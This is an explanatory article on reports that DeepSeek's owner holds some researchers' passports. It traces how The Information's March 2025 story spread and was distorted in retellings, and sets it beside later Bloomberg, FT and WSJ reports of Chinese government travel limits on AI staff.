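# Reports that DeepSeek holds its employees' passports

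## DeepSeek, its owner and the ways China limits travel

Since March 2025, news outlets have reported that the owner of DeepSeek, a Chinese artificial intelligence company, keeps the passports of some research staff, who must ask for them before going abroad. The journalists do not name their sources, and it is unclear whether the company introduced the rule on its own or at the request of officials.

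### The company behind the claim

DeepSeek develops large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and publishes them for anyone to download. It is based in Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang Province in eastern China. Liang Wenfeng, an engineer by training, founded it in July 2023 and is its chief executive. Its funding came from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang and two classmates from Zhejiang University set up in 2016 to trade by computer. In April 2023, High-Flyer announced a research lab, separate from its financial business, for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. The lab became DeepSeek three months later.

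Few people outside the AI field had heard of DeepSeek before 20 January 2025, when it released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. A week later its app was the most downloaded in Apple's App Store, ahead of OpenAI's ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reported turmoil on the markets because DeepSeek challenged OpenAI and Google while spending far less on computing. Shares in Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use to train their models, fell by about a sixth.

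The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* puts DeepSeek's staff at about 130 in early 2025, with roughly 200 more at High-Flyer. The reports concern DeepSeek's researchers, so the number of passports at issue is probably a hundred or so at most. With so small a staff, a few people had much of the knowledge behind R1. A company would worry about losing them to a rival, and a government would worry about losing them to another country, so motive alone does not help much to show whose idea the rule was.

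### Who owned it, then and now

DeepSeek had no outside investors when the passport reports appeared in March 2025. In April 2026, when the company was seeking outside capital for the first time, The Information wrote that its owner, High-Flyer, had financed it so far. *DeepSeek's Background Raises Multiple Concerns* (Brazil, 2025) places both firms in a science and technology corridor in Hangzhou that the state subsidises heavily. This location ties them to the state only weakly, and it gives officials no say in the firms' staff rules.

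Saying that High-Flyer owns DeepSeek is a simplification. By July 2026 Liang personally held about 78 percent of DeepSeek through two holding companies, though *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) still named High-Flyer as the owner that month. The difference hardly matters for the passport question, because Liang founded both firms and it would be surprising if either adopted a rule like this against Liang's wishes.

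DeepSeek received its first outside money in June 2026. The Information reported on 15 June that it had raised more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion. Under the reported terms, most investors paid into a limited partnership that Liang manages instead of buying shares in DeepSeek. They agreed to leave their money there for five years and got no voting rights. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which is state-backed, invested in DeepSeek directly, with voting rights and no lock-up. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek closes over $7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* relays The Information's account and adds that Reuters could not immediately verify it.

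TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026) puts the state fund's contribution at 1 billion yuan, compared with 20 billion from Liang and 10 billion from the internet company Tencent. The valuation is better documented than the terms because Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker whose subsidiary had invested indirectly, disclosed the deal in a regulatory filing. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) reports that the filing values DeepSeek at more than 350 billion yuan. On those figures, the state fund bought less than 0.3 percent of the company.

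DeepSeek took more state money in a second round. It began talks within weeks, paused them in July after remarks attributed to Liang went viral, and completed the round in October. TMTPost's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光*, citing foreign media, puts the total at 105.5 billion yuan from nearly 30 investors, with 27 percent from state capital. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* describes registration records that include China Mobile and China Telecom, two state-owned telephone companies. The state capital in the round comes to about 28 billion yuan, or under 5 percent of the company's 615.5 billion yuan valuation in the deal.

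None of this shows much about who decided on any rule in early 2025. The state fund got its votes about fifteen months after the first reports, so it cannot have ordered the rule as a shareholder. No state body owned shares in March 2025, but DeepSeek may still not have acted alone, because Chinese officials do not need shares to influence a private company. That same month, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang were warning AI executives against trips to the United States, according to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*. Bloomberg later reported that the government had placed formal limits on AI staff, and that the authorities picked people for their importance to the country rather than just their seniority or place of work. The new shareholders might matter a little more to whatever rule applies at DeepSeek today, though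 hardly through their votes while Liang holds a majority.

### Four ways to limit a trip abroad

Coverage of DeepSeek often treats four measures as one, though they differ in who imposes them and what happens at the airport. A hypothetical engineer, Zhao, can illustrate the differences. She trains language models at a private lab in Hangzhou and wants to fly to Vienna next month for a conference that has accepted her paper.

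The mildest of the four measures is a reporting requirement, which means telling the authorities about a planned trip abroad but not needing their permission. Some AI engineers at private firms have had to do this for some time, according to a May 2026 Bloomberg story that ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026) carries in full. Zhao gives her destination and dates and can leave without waiting for an answer. If she skips the form, she can still get to Vienna, because she has her passport and the border officers have no instruction about her. Any trouble comes afterwards, and Bloomberg's sources mention no particular penalty. The requirement can still discourage travel, since an official who knows about a trip can telephone and advise against it. Such advice, like the warnings about the United States, is weaker than any of the four measures because Zhao breaks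 no rule by ignoring it.

Under an approval requirement, Zhao submits much the same information but has to wait for permission. The authorities also impose this requirement, and Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that it applied to some AI staff at private companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. By September it also applied to some of their families. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk summarizing Bloomberg's reporting, writes that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now need permission even for short trips, but that this is not a blanket ban on leaving.

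It is harder to say what would happen if Zhao went to the airport without permission, because that depends on whether anyone has passed her name to the immigration authorities. Song and Guan, lawyers writing for the Chinese firm Han Kun about public officials, say that failing to get one's organisation's approval is generally an internal matter, and that border officers can enforce a restriction only once a competent authority has formally imposed it and notified immigration. The comparison is loose, because Zhao is not a public official and would need approval from a government agency, not her employer. Still, it suggests that if the agency has only told Zhao she needs permission, she may well get through and face the consequences when she returns. If the agency has also formally restricted her travel and notified immigration, an officer would turn her back at passport control.

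Under passport holding, Zhao's employer keeps her passport, perhaps in a safe in the personnel department, and she must ask for it before a trip. Bloomberg notes in the same May story that Chinese state-owned enterprises are known to do this with senior executives and Communist Party officials. If the lab refuses, Zhao cannot board the plane because she has no passport to show the airline. The border police have no record against her, however, so she could leave the same evening if the lab returned her passport that afternoon. Holding her passport prevents her from taking a family holiday in Thailand as well as attending a conference in Vienna.

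An employer can also forbid a trip without holding anyone's passport. If Zhao's manager told her that the lab did not allow her to go, she could still travel, but she would risk her job. The original report, in The Information, opens by saying that DeepSeek executives forbid some staff to travel abroad freely, which could describe a ban of this kind or one enforced by holding passports.

An exit ban is the most severe measure. The authorities issue an order naming Zhao and barring her from leaving China, and immigration officers stop her at the border even if she has a valid passport and her employer's support. She can't apply for permission to leave, although she may be able to challenge the decision. She may not know about the ban beforehand. Under the State Council regulation in force since 15 September 2026, which Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*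 (2026) translates, the authority must normally give the person written reasons, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Bloomberg's May story mentions a case from the AI industry that the Financial Times had reported. The authorities barred two co-founders of Manus, a startup that had moved from China to Singapore, from leaving China while investigating its sale to Meta.

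These measures can be combined, which causes much of the confusion. Suppose an agency tells Zhao that she needs its approval to travel, then asks her lab to keep her passport until she gets it. Zhao would correctly tell her friends that her employer had taken her passport. A reporter who heard this from one of them could write an accurate story about passport holding without learning that the agency was involved. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* similarly observes that some people present the surrender of passports as corporate policy and others as government guidance, and that the two blur in practice. Ambiguous wording adds to the confusion. According to NDTV, High-Flyer holds the passports so that key employees cannot leave the country "without approval", which could mean the employer's approval or the government's.

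So an employer that holds passports may be acting on its own initiative or someone else's, and a government approval requirement does not imply that any employer holds a passport. Sightings of staff abroad also don't rule out every restriction. If Zhao is seen in Vienna, no exit ban was in force against her when she left, but she may still have reported the trip, waited weeks for an agency's permission, and collected her passport from the safe before her flight.

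### The main reports by date

- 1 March 2025: The Wall Street Journal reports that Chinese officials are advising AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States.
- 14 March 2025: The Information reports that DeepSeek executives have forbidden some research staff to travel abroad freely.
- March 2025: Other outlets, NDTV and The Decoder among them, report that DeepSeek staff have had to give up their passports.
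- 26 May 2026: Bloomberg reports that some AI staff at private firms, including DeepSeek, need official approval before going abroad.
- May 2026: The Next Web repeats the claim about DeepSeek passports in an article on Bloomberg's story.
- 28 September 2026: Bloomberg reports that the approval requirement now extends to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives.

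## The original report of March 2025

Juro Osawa and Qianer Liu first reported the story in *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded*, which The Information published at 6:51 a.m. Pacific time on 14 March 2025. Other sites covered it within a day. DigiBanglaTech's *China's Tightened Tactics on AI* (2025), for instance, appeared on 15 March and relied on a summary by TechCrunch, an American technology site.

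Anyone can read the headline and first two paragraphs of The Information's article, but the passport detail appears only in the part for subscribers, so most people who have heard it probably got it from another outlet's summary.

### The two paragraphs outside the paywall

Three people "familiar with the company" told Osawa and Liu that in recent weeks DeepSeek executives had forbidden some employees who develop AI models to travel abroad freely. Two other people, "with knowledge of the situation", told them that the government of Zhejiang Province had begun screening potential investors before they could meet company leaders in person. The reporters join the claims with "meanwhile", presenting them as simultaneous without saying that one caused the other.

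This wording is the best evidence in the original report for company policy, but it shows only who gave staff the order, not whether an official had asked for it. Osawa and Liu introduce both claims by saying that DeepSeek's fame has led to "restrictions on how the company operates". That sounds more like outside pressure than the company's own choice, though one sentence covering both claims is bound to be imprecise.

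Someone who cannot travel abroad "freely" may still be able to travel with permission, so outlets that wrote of a "travel ban" described a stricter restriction than the opening paragraphs do.

"In recent weeks" gives a rough starting date. DeepSeek had released R1 less than eight weeks before the report, so executives probably introduced the rule in February or early March. The timing fits either explanation. Officials were warning AI executives against trips to the United States around the same time, and DeepSeek had just become a company whose engineers competitors would have liked to hire.

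### Reconstructing the passport claim

The source closest to the subscriber-only article is a short post by Kylie Robison, a senior AI reporter at The Verge, another American technology site. The Verge Today's *DeepSeek engineers have handed in their China passports* reproduces the post, which quotes a phrase from the article. NDTV, Firstpost's *Why DeepSeek has banned its employees from leaving China* (2025) and, from South Korea, The Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* are among those that paraphrase the article. A claim about headhunters appears much later, in Noqta's *China Limits Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at DeepSeek, Alibaba* (2026).

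| Detail | Who reports it | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Executives forbade some AI research staff to travel abroad freely | The Information | Original, free text |
| Zhejiang officials screened potential investors before meetings | The Information | Original, free text |
| The aim was to protect trade secrets "or even state secrets" | The Verge Today | Second-hand, as a direct quotation |
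| DeepSeek took the passports of some key employees | The Verge Today | Second-hand, paraphrased |
| High-Flyer holds the passports | NDTV, Firstpost, The Asia Business Daily | Second-hand or further, paraphrased |
| The passports belong mainly to research and development staff | NDTV, The Asia Business Daily | Second-hand or further, paraphrased |
| DeepSeek has about 130 staff and High-Flyer about 200 | The Decoder | Uncertain, since The Decoder gives no source |
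| Officials told headhunters to stop recruiting from DeepSeek | Noqta | Uncertain, since Noqta credits Bloomberg |

The outlets differ on which company has the passports. Robison writes that DeepSeek took them, while the others name High-Flyer. They could both be right if, for example, a DeepSeek manager collected the passports and High-Flyer's personnel department stored them. The difference matters little because Liang is in charge of both firms.

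The reports don't mention High-Flyer's own staff. A hedge fund also has trade secrets, because a trading strategy loses much of its value once competitors copy it. If Liang had become more anxious about secrets in general, High-Flyer's traders would have been an obvious group to include, but the rule seems to have covered only people who build AI models. This is slight evidence that the worry was about AI in particular. Officials certainly had that worry, but the founder of a company that had just become world-famous for AI would have had it too.

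Robison's quotation gives the purpose as preventing leaks of "confidential information that could constitute trade secrets or even state secrets". A company can take its own steps to protect its trade secrets, but state secrets are a legal category, and people whose posts give them access to such secrets need approval to travel abroad. If an authority had classified some of DeepSeek's work, state direction would be the natural explanation for the rule. But "could constitute" does not establish that any work was classified, and "or even" suggests that state secrets were the more remote possibility. The wording seems to reflect the caution of a company that does not know how officials will classify its work and wants to keep engineers from discussing it abroad before it does. It might also be how an official put the matter to Liang. Robison's post does not make clear whether executives gave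 staff this reason or the sources inferred it.

The Decoder remarks that the restrictions contrast sharply with DeepSeek's image as a champion of open AI, but they contradict it less than it seems. Anyone can run a model that DeepSeek publishes, but they do not get its training data, the experiments that failed or the plans for the next model. A researcher knows much of this. Keeping their passport would not stop them from emailing it to someone, so the measure makes more sense as protection against losing people, or against someone questioning them abroad, than against leaks of documents.

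### Investors and headhunters

On 19 February 2025, less than four weeks before the passport story, the same two reporters wrote in The Information that DeepSeek was considering outside money for the first time. Until then it had avoided investors, partly because they might press it to make money from its products too quickly. So when the screening of investors was reported in March, people already wanted to buy a stake, and the founder had not decided whether to sell one.

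Osawa and Liu report that investors must satisfy the provincial government before they can meet DeepSeek's leaders. Their phrase "any potential investors" appears to include Chinese ones. In the free text, they do not explain what the officials look for or whether DeepSeek asked for their help. It may have, since a small company with a reluctant founder and many would-be investors might have welcomed an official who turned most of them away.

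NDTV goes further and reports that the government has a direct role in deciding who can invest, while Osawa and Liu's opening mentions only meetings. The practical difference may be small, because a province that can block an investor's meeting can probably prevent the deal.

The screening matters to the passport question mainly because it shows officials dealing with DeepSeek directly by mid-March 2025. If the two sources are right, the provincial government already had a say in who met the company's leaders, and asking about staff travel would have been a small further step, which makes it more plausible that the state was behind the travel restrictions. But Osawa and Liu were clearly willing to name the government when their sources did. An official order to keep researchers in China would have been a bigger story than one from executives, and they would presumably have put it in the opening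 if anyone had told them of one. Most likely, their three sources on travel either knew of no such order or did not know where the rule came from.

The claim that Zhejiang authorities told headhunters to stop recruiting from DeepSeek has much weaker support. Noqta, a Tunisian technology site, reported it in May 2026 and cited only Bloomberg. The March 2025 accounts by The Verge, NDTV, Firstpost and The Decoder don't mention headhunters. Still, Noqta puts the claim in the same sentence as the investor screening, which The Information had reported fourteen months earlier, so both may come from the paywalled part of The Information's article by way of Bloomberg. The headhunter claim should carry little weight until someone finds it in a better source.

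If this claim is true, it matters more than the investor screening, because it would show that officials were trying to keep staff at DeepSeek. It would also suggest a wider aim than stopping leaks to foreigners. A headhunter can move an engineer from DeepSeek to Alibaba, another Chinese company in the same city, and the engineer doesn't need a passport to make that move. Officials who objected to it would be protecting DeepSeek as a company, and its executives would have good reason to agree with them.

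### Whether The Information said who decided

The Decoder states twice that it is unclear whether the restrictions came from the company or from the Chinese authorities. Many later discussions of the case start from this uncertainty, but The Decoder does not attribute it to Osawa and Liu. They may have written further down in their report that they could not establish who had ordered the rule. Or The Decoder's writer may have noticed that one claim involved executives and the other involved officials, and concluded that nobody could be sure how the two were connected.

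Other accounts do not settle this. Firstpost, citing The Information, says DeepSeek was working under stricter "government-influenced" regulations. The Ukrainian site dev.ua, in *Key engineers of China's DeepSeek AI have had their passports confiscated*, writes that unnamed sources suggest the decision was in line with the government. Neither quotes Osawa and Liu on the point. Both phrases are also vague enough to describe a company that acted alone, expecting officials to approve.

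The uncertainty is safest to cite as The Decoder's own, though it is reasonable whatever its source. The Decoder is less careful about motive. It suggests that investor screening and passport holding were both probably meant to prevent data leaks and unwanted acquisitions. Screening investors might prevent an acquisition, but it is hard to see how keeping a researcher's passport would.

### What three unnamed people can establish

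Suppose that Zhao, the hypothetical engineer, works at DeepSeek and is one of the three sources. If someone from personnel asks her to bring in her passport, she knows about the request firsthand. She also knows what reason personnel gave and which colleagues at nearby desks got the same request. She wouldn't know whether a provincial official had called Liang first. Accounts from three people like Zhao would be good evidence that the company collected passports, but not of whose idea it was.

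An executive would be better placed to know about the telephone call but could be a less reliable source on it. Executives have a reason to blame the government for an unpopular rule they impose, and a reason to say nothing if an official has spoken to them privately. Osawa and Liu do not indicate in the free text whether any of their sources was senior enough for this to matter.

Three sources are also weaker evidence if they are not independent. If Zhao told two friends about her passport and all three later spoke to a reporter, only Zhao would have first-hand knowledge. The description "familiar with the company" does not rule this out, since it could cover an investor or a former colleague. The Information sometimes claims more for its sources, as in January 2026, when it attributed a story about DeepSeek's next model to two people "with direct knowledge of the plan". But DeepSeek is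 so small that a precise description could come close to identifying a source, so the reporters may have chosen a vague one on purpose.

It is also unclear how many of the three sources spoke about passports. Robison cites three anonymous sources for the passports and the secrets, which matches the number in the free text. But Osawa and Liu cite those three people for the general statement that executives had restricted travel. All three may have described passports, or one may have while the others knew only that colleagues could no longer travel freely.

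The reporters' record makes the story more credible. Osawa, who works from Hong Kong, previously covered Chinese technology companies for the Wall Street Journal and, according to The Information, was on a team that won a New York Press Club award in 2015 for stories on Alibaba. The reporters' April 2026 story about DeepSeek's first outside fundraising, written with their colleague Jing Yang and based on five sources, also held up. The Information has been less reliable on timing. Its staff wrote in January 2026 that DeepSeek would release its V4 model in the coming weeks, and in early April Liu still expected it within the next few weeks. This is a mild criticism, since companies change their release dates, and it has little bearing on a story about something that had already happened. Given the reporters' record, it would be surprising if no restriction on travel existed.

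Several details that would help explain the rule are missing from the free part of the report and from accounts of the rest.

- **A written rule.** A notice to staff would show who issued it and might cite a law or an official request. If managers gave the instruction orally, there may be no document for anyone to find.
- **The number affected.** Osawa and Liu write "some", and The Decoder states that the exact number is unclear. It could be five senior researchers or most of the technical staff. A list of five might reflect somebody's judgement about individuals, whereas a rule for everyone who trains models looks more like ordinary company security.
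- **The duration.** The reporters give a rough start but no end. DeepSeek might have meant the rule to last until it released its next model, or indefinitely. It is also unclear what happened to the passport of someone who resigned, which would be a good test of whether the company was guarding its own staff or helping to keep experts in the country.
- **A refused trip.** No account describes an employee who asked for a passport back and did not get it. Without such a case, it is impossible to tell whether the rule stopped people from travelling or mostly added a form and a conversation with a manager.

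### "National treasure"

Osawa and Liu write in their opening that DeepSeek's sudden fame has earned it "a status akin to national treasure", which is their own description of how China regards the company. The headline omits "akin to" and calls DeepSeek "a National Treasure in China", which several outlets mistook for an official title. The mistake matters for the passport question because a government that had formally singled out DeepSeek would seem likelier to have ordered restrictions on its staff.

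NDTV reported that Xi Jinping's administration had "labelled" DeepSeek a national treasure, and Firstpost wrote much the same on 17 March. The Asia Business Daily more cautiously mentioned reports suggesting that Chinese leaders had used the phrase. None of them names an official, a speech or a date. Someone in government may have used the words, and Osawa and Liu may have quoted them later in the article, but reporters with such a quotation would hardly have opened with "akin to".

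Chinese officials did show DeepSeek considerable favour at the time. The Decoder reports that Liang had begun receiving invitations to meet the country's leaders and that local governments were adopting DeepSeek's models. According to GZERO Media, Xi met leading figures in AI that February and urged them to keep a "sense of national duty". This makes the reporters' description fair and shows that the leadership expected something from AI companies in return, but a general appeal to duty is very different from an instruction to collect passports.

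## How other outlets retold the report

After The Information published its story on 14 March 2025, The Verge, TechCrunch and at least ten other outlets repeated it. None of them appears to have spoken to anyone at DeepSeek, so the dozen articles seem to rest on a single investigation. A reader who thinks the passport detail is 85 percent likely to be right after reading The Information's article should still think it about 85 percent likely after reading the others, because if the original sources were mistaken, the other articles repeat the mistake.

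### The chain in March 2025

Many outlets took the story from The Verge or TechCrunch. Kylie Robison's post for The Verge, which The Verge Today reproduces, is a headline and two sentences, and it credits The Information. dev.ua credits Robison and, through Robison, The Information. Asianet Newsable's *China's AI 'National Treasure' DeepSeek restricts engineers' travel over data leak fears* attributes the passport claim to "reports from The Verge". Firstpost quotes part of Robison's post almost word for word but attributes the words to The Information. Novyny.LIVE's *DeepSeek developers now under travel restrictions from China* cites Firstpost, so there are three outlets (Firstpost, The Verge and The Information) between Novyny.LIVE and the people who spoke to The Information.

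The Asia Business Daily says TechCrunch, citing The Information, reported the story "on the 22nd", a week after DigiBanglaTech had summarised it. The date is probably a mistake, but it could make readers think something new had come out. TechCrunch asked DeepSeek for comment, which is the only sign of new reporting in any of these accounts. DigiBanglaTech mentions no reply.

Some outlets make the evidence look stronger than it is. NDTV credits The Information with the passport story and separately writes that Robison "cited three unnamed sources" on the purpose of the travel bans. In Robison's post, those three sources are The Information's. A reader of NDTV could reasonably conclude that The Verge had found three more people.

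The Decoder, which is more careful than most outlets, attributes the passport claim to "insiders" and does not name The Information in its text. Its next paragraph, on Zhejiang officials who screen investors before meetings, closely follows The Information's opening, so the insiders are almost certainly The Information's sources.

The retellings are better evidence of what The Information published than of what DeepSeek did. Robison quotes a phrase that isn't in the article's free opening, so Robison had evidently read the rest. TechCrunch's writer reported that High-Flyer was keeping the passports, a detail that is in neither the free opening nor Robison's post, so that writer had presumably read the rest too. Two journalists are unlikely to have misread the same article in the same way, so The Information almost certainly did report that some staff had given up their passports. That claim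 still rests on The Information's own sources.

### Who took the passports

The outlets agree that some employees gave up their passports but disagree on who took them. Often a single outlet gives more than one answer. Jain's *China Declares DeepSeek a National Treasure, Imposes Travel Ban on Engineers* names China in the headline and DeepSeek in the text. *Chinese Authorities Impose Restrictions on DeepSeek Employees*, from ForkLog, a site that mainly covers cryptocurrency, describes High-Flyer as being forced to act. The table compares these wordings with The Information's free opening, which does not mention passports.

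| Outlet | Who acted | Does it go beyond The Information's free opening? |
|---|---|---|
| The Verge Today | DeepSeek "has taken the passports" | Adds the passports, probably from the subscriber-only text |
| NDTV | High-Flyer "is holding onto the passports" | Adds the passports and High-Flyer, probably from the same text |
| ForkLog | High-Flyer "has been compelled to store" the documents | Yes, by implying that someone forced High-Flyer |
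| Jain | China in the headline, DeepSeek in the text | The headline does |
| Novyny.LIVE | China in the headline, High-Flyer in the text | The headline does |
| The Asia Business Daily | The Chinese government, then High-Flyer | Yes, by making the government the one that confiscated them |
| Firstpost | High-Flyer, then DeepSeek, then China | Yes, in its closing remarks on China |

ForkLog's "compelled" is close to a claim of state direction, but ForkLog doesn't say who compelled High-Flyer, and the verb may be an accident of translation. ForkLog also publishes in Russian, and its English version quotes "commercial or even state secrets" where Robison has "trade secrets or even state secrets". The usual Russian term for a trade secret translates literally as "commercial secret", so someone probably translated the quotation into Russian and then back into English. The Ukrainian site dev.ua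 has the same altered wording, and it also changes Robison's "travel ban" to an "entry ban". Since these sites changed the wording of a direct quotation, a single verb in a paraphrase should count for very little.

The Asia Business Daily contradicts itself more openly. Its first sentence says the Chinese government confiscated the passports, and two sentences later it says High-Flyer did. The article doesn't suggest that the government used High-Flyer as its agent, which could make both statements true. More likely, the writer took the second statement from TechCrunch and wrote the first as a summary, using "the Chinese government" loosely for everyone involved.

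Firstpost gives even more versions. It first says the company asked some key employees not to go abroad. It then says High-Flyer is holding passports, quotes Robison's line that DeepSeek has taken them, and ends by writing that China is defending its technology "by seizing passports". Firstpost also writes that the government had issued an order prohibiting AI experts from visiting the United States, though further down it says only that officials advised against such trips, which is what The Wall Street Journal had reported. Readers who believed there had been an order would easily believe that the state had taken the passports too.

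TechCrunch's article was probably the first to link the government to the travel restrictions. DigiBanglaTech, summarising TechCrunch, writes that DeepSeek operates under "stringent government regulations", and The Asia Business Daily credits TechCrunch with much the same statement. Firstpost uses the phrase "government-influenced regulations" in a similar sentence. The Information's free opening describes two separate matters: executives restricting travel and the province screening investors. A writer fitting both into one sentence could easily have called them government restrictions. Later writers only had to drop the word "influenced" to describe a government rule, which a headline could then present as a confiscation.

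TechCrunch may have taken the description from the subscriber-only part of The Information's article. If Osawa and Liu called the travel rule government-influenced there, that would be real evidence of state direction. But Robison, who had evidently read the article, does not mention the government, and The Decoder says the rule's origin is unclear, which would be odd if The Information had attributed it to officials.

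By contrast, one sentence in dev.ua suggests that DeepSeek was being careful on its own account. Citing The Information, dev.ua says that well-known companies in sensitive sectors often take strict measures to control information, given China's rules on technology and data security. No other outlet includes this sentence, though, and it reads like background that a writer added to fill out a short story, so it deserves no more weight than ForkLog's "compelled".

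### The passports in coverage of Bloomberg's story

Fourteen months later, several outlets added the claim about DeepSeek passports to their accounts of a separate Bloomberg report on the approval requirement for AI staff. Bloomberg published it at 8:12 a.m. UTC on 26 May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). In the full text carried by ThePrint, passports come up only once, in the remark about state-owned enterprises. Bloomberg's reporters do not mention High-Flyer or write that DeepSeek holds anyone's passport.

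The Next Web covered Bloomberg's story on the same day. It reported that the controls began at DeepSeek "earlier this year" and that the first publicly reported case came in "March". In an article from May 2026, both phrases mean 2026. Yet The Next Web also places the March case shortly after the release of R1 and around the time of the Wall Street Journal's report on official warnings, both of which date from early 2025. The article evidently describes the right events but misdates them by a year. The writer may have carried over "earlier this year" from a 2025 article without noticing. Robison's post uses the same phrase about R1.

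If DeepSeek had begun collecting passports in March 2026, two months before Bloomberg's report, the passport rule would look like a trial run for the approval requirement, and officials would be the obvious suspects. The Next Web's headline, on China extending its curbs "from DeepSeek to other private firms", presents events this way. In fact, more than a year separates the two reports. The government could still have been behind both measures, but Bloomberg does not say that the approval requirement grew out of anything DeepSeek had done.

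The Next Web also presents passport surrender as part of what Bloomberg found. Right after crediting Bloomberg with the news of wider controls, it writes that top engineers now have to surrender their passports to their employers because their work might give them access to "a state or commercial secret". Robison quoted nearly the same reason from The Information in 2025, but it was about DeepSeek alone. Bloomberg's text mentions neither this reason nor private firms holding passports. The Next Web may have had another source, but it names none, and the similarity to the 2025 wording suggests that it applied an old detail about one company to the whole industry.

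The Next Web also writes that the affected group is growing from a handful of DeepSeek staff to several thousand researchers, whereas Bloomberg writes that it is unclear how broadly the curbs will apply. The Next Web calls the passport requirement an informal exit ban, which makes an employer's rule sound like a government measure.

Other sites made similar additions. Noqta attributes both the claim about DeepSeek passports and the claim about headhunters to Bloomberg. *China Expands AI Talent Exit Controls* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet King of Computer Media, names both Alibaba and DeepSeek in a headline about employers asking executives for their passports. No earlier account had said this of Alibaba. The claim was probably extended to Alibaba because Bloomberg had named the two companies together.

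King of Computer Media correctly dates the DeepSeek report to March 2025 but credits it to "Singaporean media". The writer had most likely read a Singapore outlet's version of The Information's story. A reader who sees both credits could think there were two reports, one American and one Singaporean. The article also describes the change between 2025 and 2026 as a move from "corporate self-governance" to state control. This is the clearest statement in any retelling that the 2025 rule was company policy, but the writer offers no support for it.

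Some errors also came from applying details about one subject to another. The Next Web mentions Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance, three other Chinese AI companies, because officials had told them in April 2026 to reject American investment unless they had clearance. Mentat's *Passports to the firm* lists the same three companies, in the same order, as reportedly covered by the travel restrictions. Bloomberg's text names none of them. Mentat also repeats The Next Web's point that the passport rule works without judicial review. Mentat's writer, or software, probably used The Next Web or a text derived from it, and moved the three companies from the investment rule to the travel rule.

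Outlets that stayed closer to Bloomberg do not mention passports at DeepSeek. Semafor's *China's AI talent war heats up* describes the travel restrictions at Alibaba and DeepSeek, then discusses pay. Fortune's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026) mentions passport holding, but only for academics, public employees and executives of state-owned enterprises. This is slightly broader than Bloomberg's text, which says that academics face travel restrictions but not that anyone holds their passports. The change is small and harmless here, but the same kind of change put the passports of Alibaba's executives into a headline.

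### The December 2025 date

Two of the sites that covered Bloomberg's story give a different starting date for the passport rule. AI Tool Briefing's *China Locks Down AI Talent*, a guide for businesses that buy AI services, says High-Flyer began informally holding the passports of some DeepSeek executives around December 2025. Mentat writes that High-Flyer "was said to be holding staff passports as early as December 2025", but doesn't say who made the claim.

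AI Tool Briefing credits Bloomberg near the top and, further down, GreatAndhra, an Indian news and entertainment site that it says was drawing on earlier coverage. It cites GreatAndhra for the detail that staff gave up their passports because their work touched on possible state secrets. That detail comes from The Information's report of March 2025, so the earlier coverage was probably that story, and someone who repeated it got the month wrong.

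Bloomberg's story is unlikely to be the source. Neither the full text at ThePrint nor the opening at Bloomberg Law mentions December or High-Flyer, and the Bloomberg Law page shows one publication time and no update. News agencies often expand a story during the day, so a longer version with a line about December could exist. But when Fortune wrote about Bloomberg's report the next day, it listed the kinds of people whose passports Chinese employers hold and did not mention DeepSeek in that list. It probably would have if Bloomberg had reported that DeepSeek's owner held passports.

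There might also have been a separate report in December 2025 that neither site names properly. AI Tool Briefing writes about executives, whereas in the 2025 accounts executives imposed the rule on research staff. Both dates could be right if High-Flyer began holding researchers' passports in the spring and executives' passports in December. But no known report from that month supports this, and AI Tool Briefing's wording could also come from a writer misremembering who restricted whom. For now the December claim has no known source and should not count as evidence about DeepSeek.

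No reliable account shows whether DeepSeek was still holding passports even a month after The Information's March report. If that report was right, the practice can't have begun in December, but a sound report from December could have been evidence that it had continued.

The date also affects the argument over who was responsible. In the reports whose dates are known, the official warnings and the passport story came out within two weeks of each other in March 2025, so the passports belong at the start of the timeline, alongside the official advice. AI Tool Briefing instead puts High-Flyer's holding of passports in December, after officials gave advice in March 2025 and before the government required approval the following May. That order makes the passports look like the middle stage of a government policy that hardened step by step.

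## Reports of government limits on AI staff travel

The Wall Street Journal, the Financial Times and Bloomberg have each investigated how Chinese authorities limit travel by people who work in AI. The Journal published its report two weeks before The Information's story about DeepSeek, and the other two published theirs a year or more after it. All three had their own sources, so their reports are new evidence, unlike the retellings of The Information's story. But the evidence is about the state, and none of the three set out to explain what happened to passports at DeepSeek.

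| Report | Who faces the limit | Measure | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Wall Street Journal, about 1 March 2025 | Leading AI founders, executives and researchers | Advice against visiting the US and its allies, plus a reporting requirement for those who go | Number not given |
| Financial Times, 25 March 2026 | Two co-founders of Manus | Exit ban | Three on the summons, two of them on the ban |
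| Bloomberg, 26 May 2026 | Some founders, researchers and executives at private firms, including DeepSeek | Approval requirement | Number not given |
| Bloomberg, 28 September 2026 | Also spouses and children of some AI and chip executives | Approval requirement | At least two on the families |

### Advice against trips to the United States

Outlets date the Journal's story to 28 February or 1 March 2025, presumably because of the time difference between New York and Asia. According to Timsina's (2025) summary for Reuters, *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*, the authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. They were also discouraging executives in AI and other sensitive industries, such as robotics, from visiting American allies unless a trip was absolutely necessary. Executives who went anyway had to report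 their plans beforehand and, after returning, tell officials what they did and whom they met.

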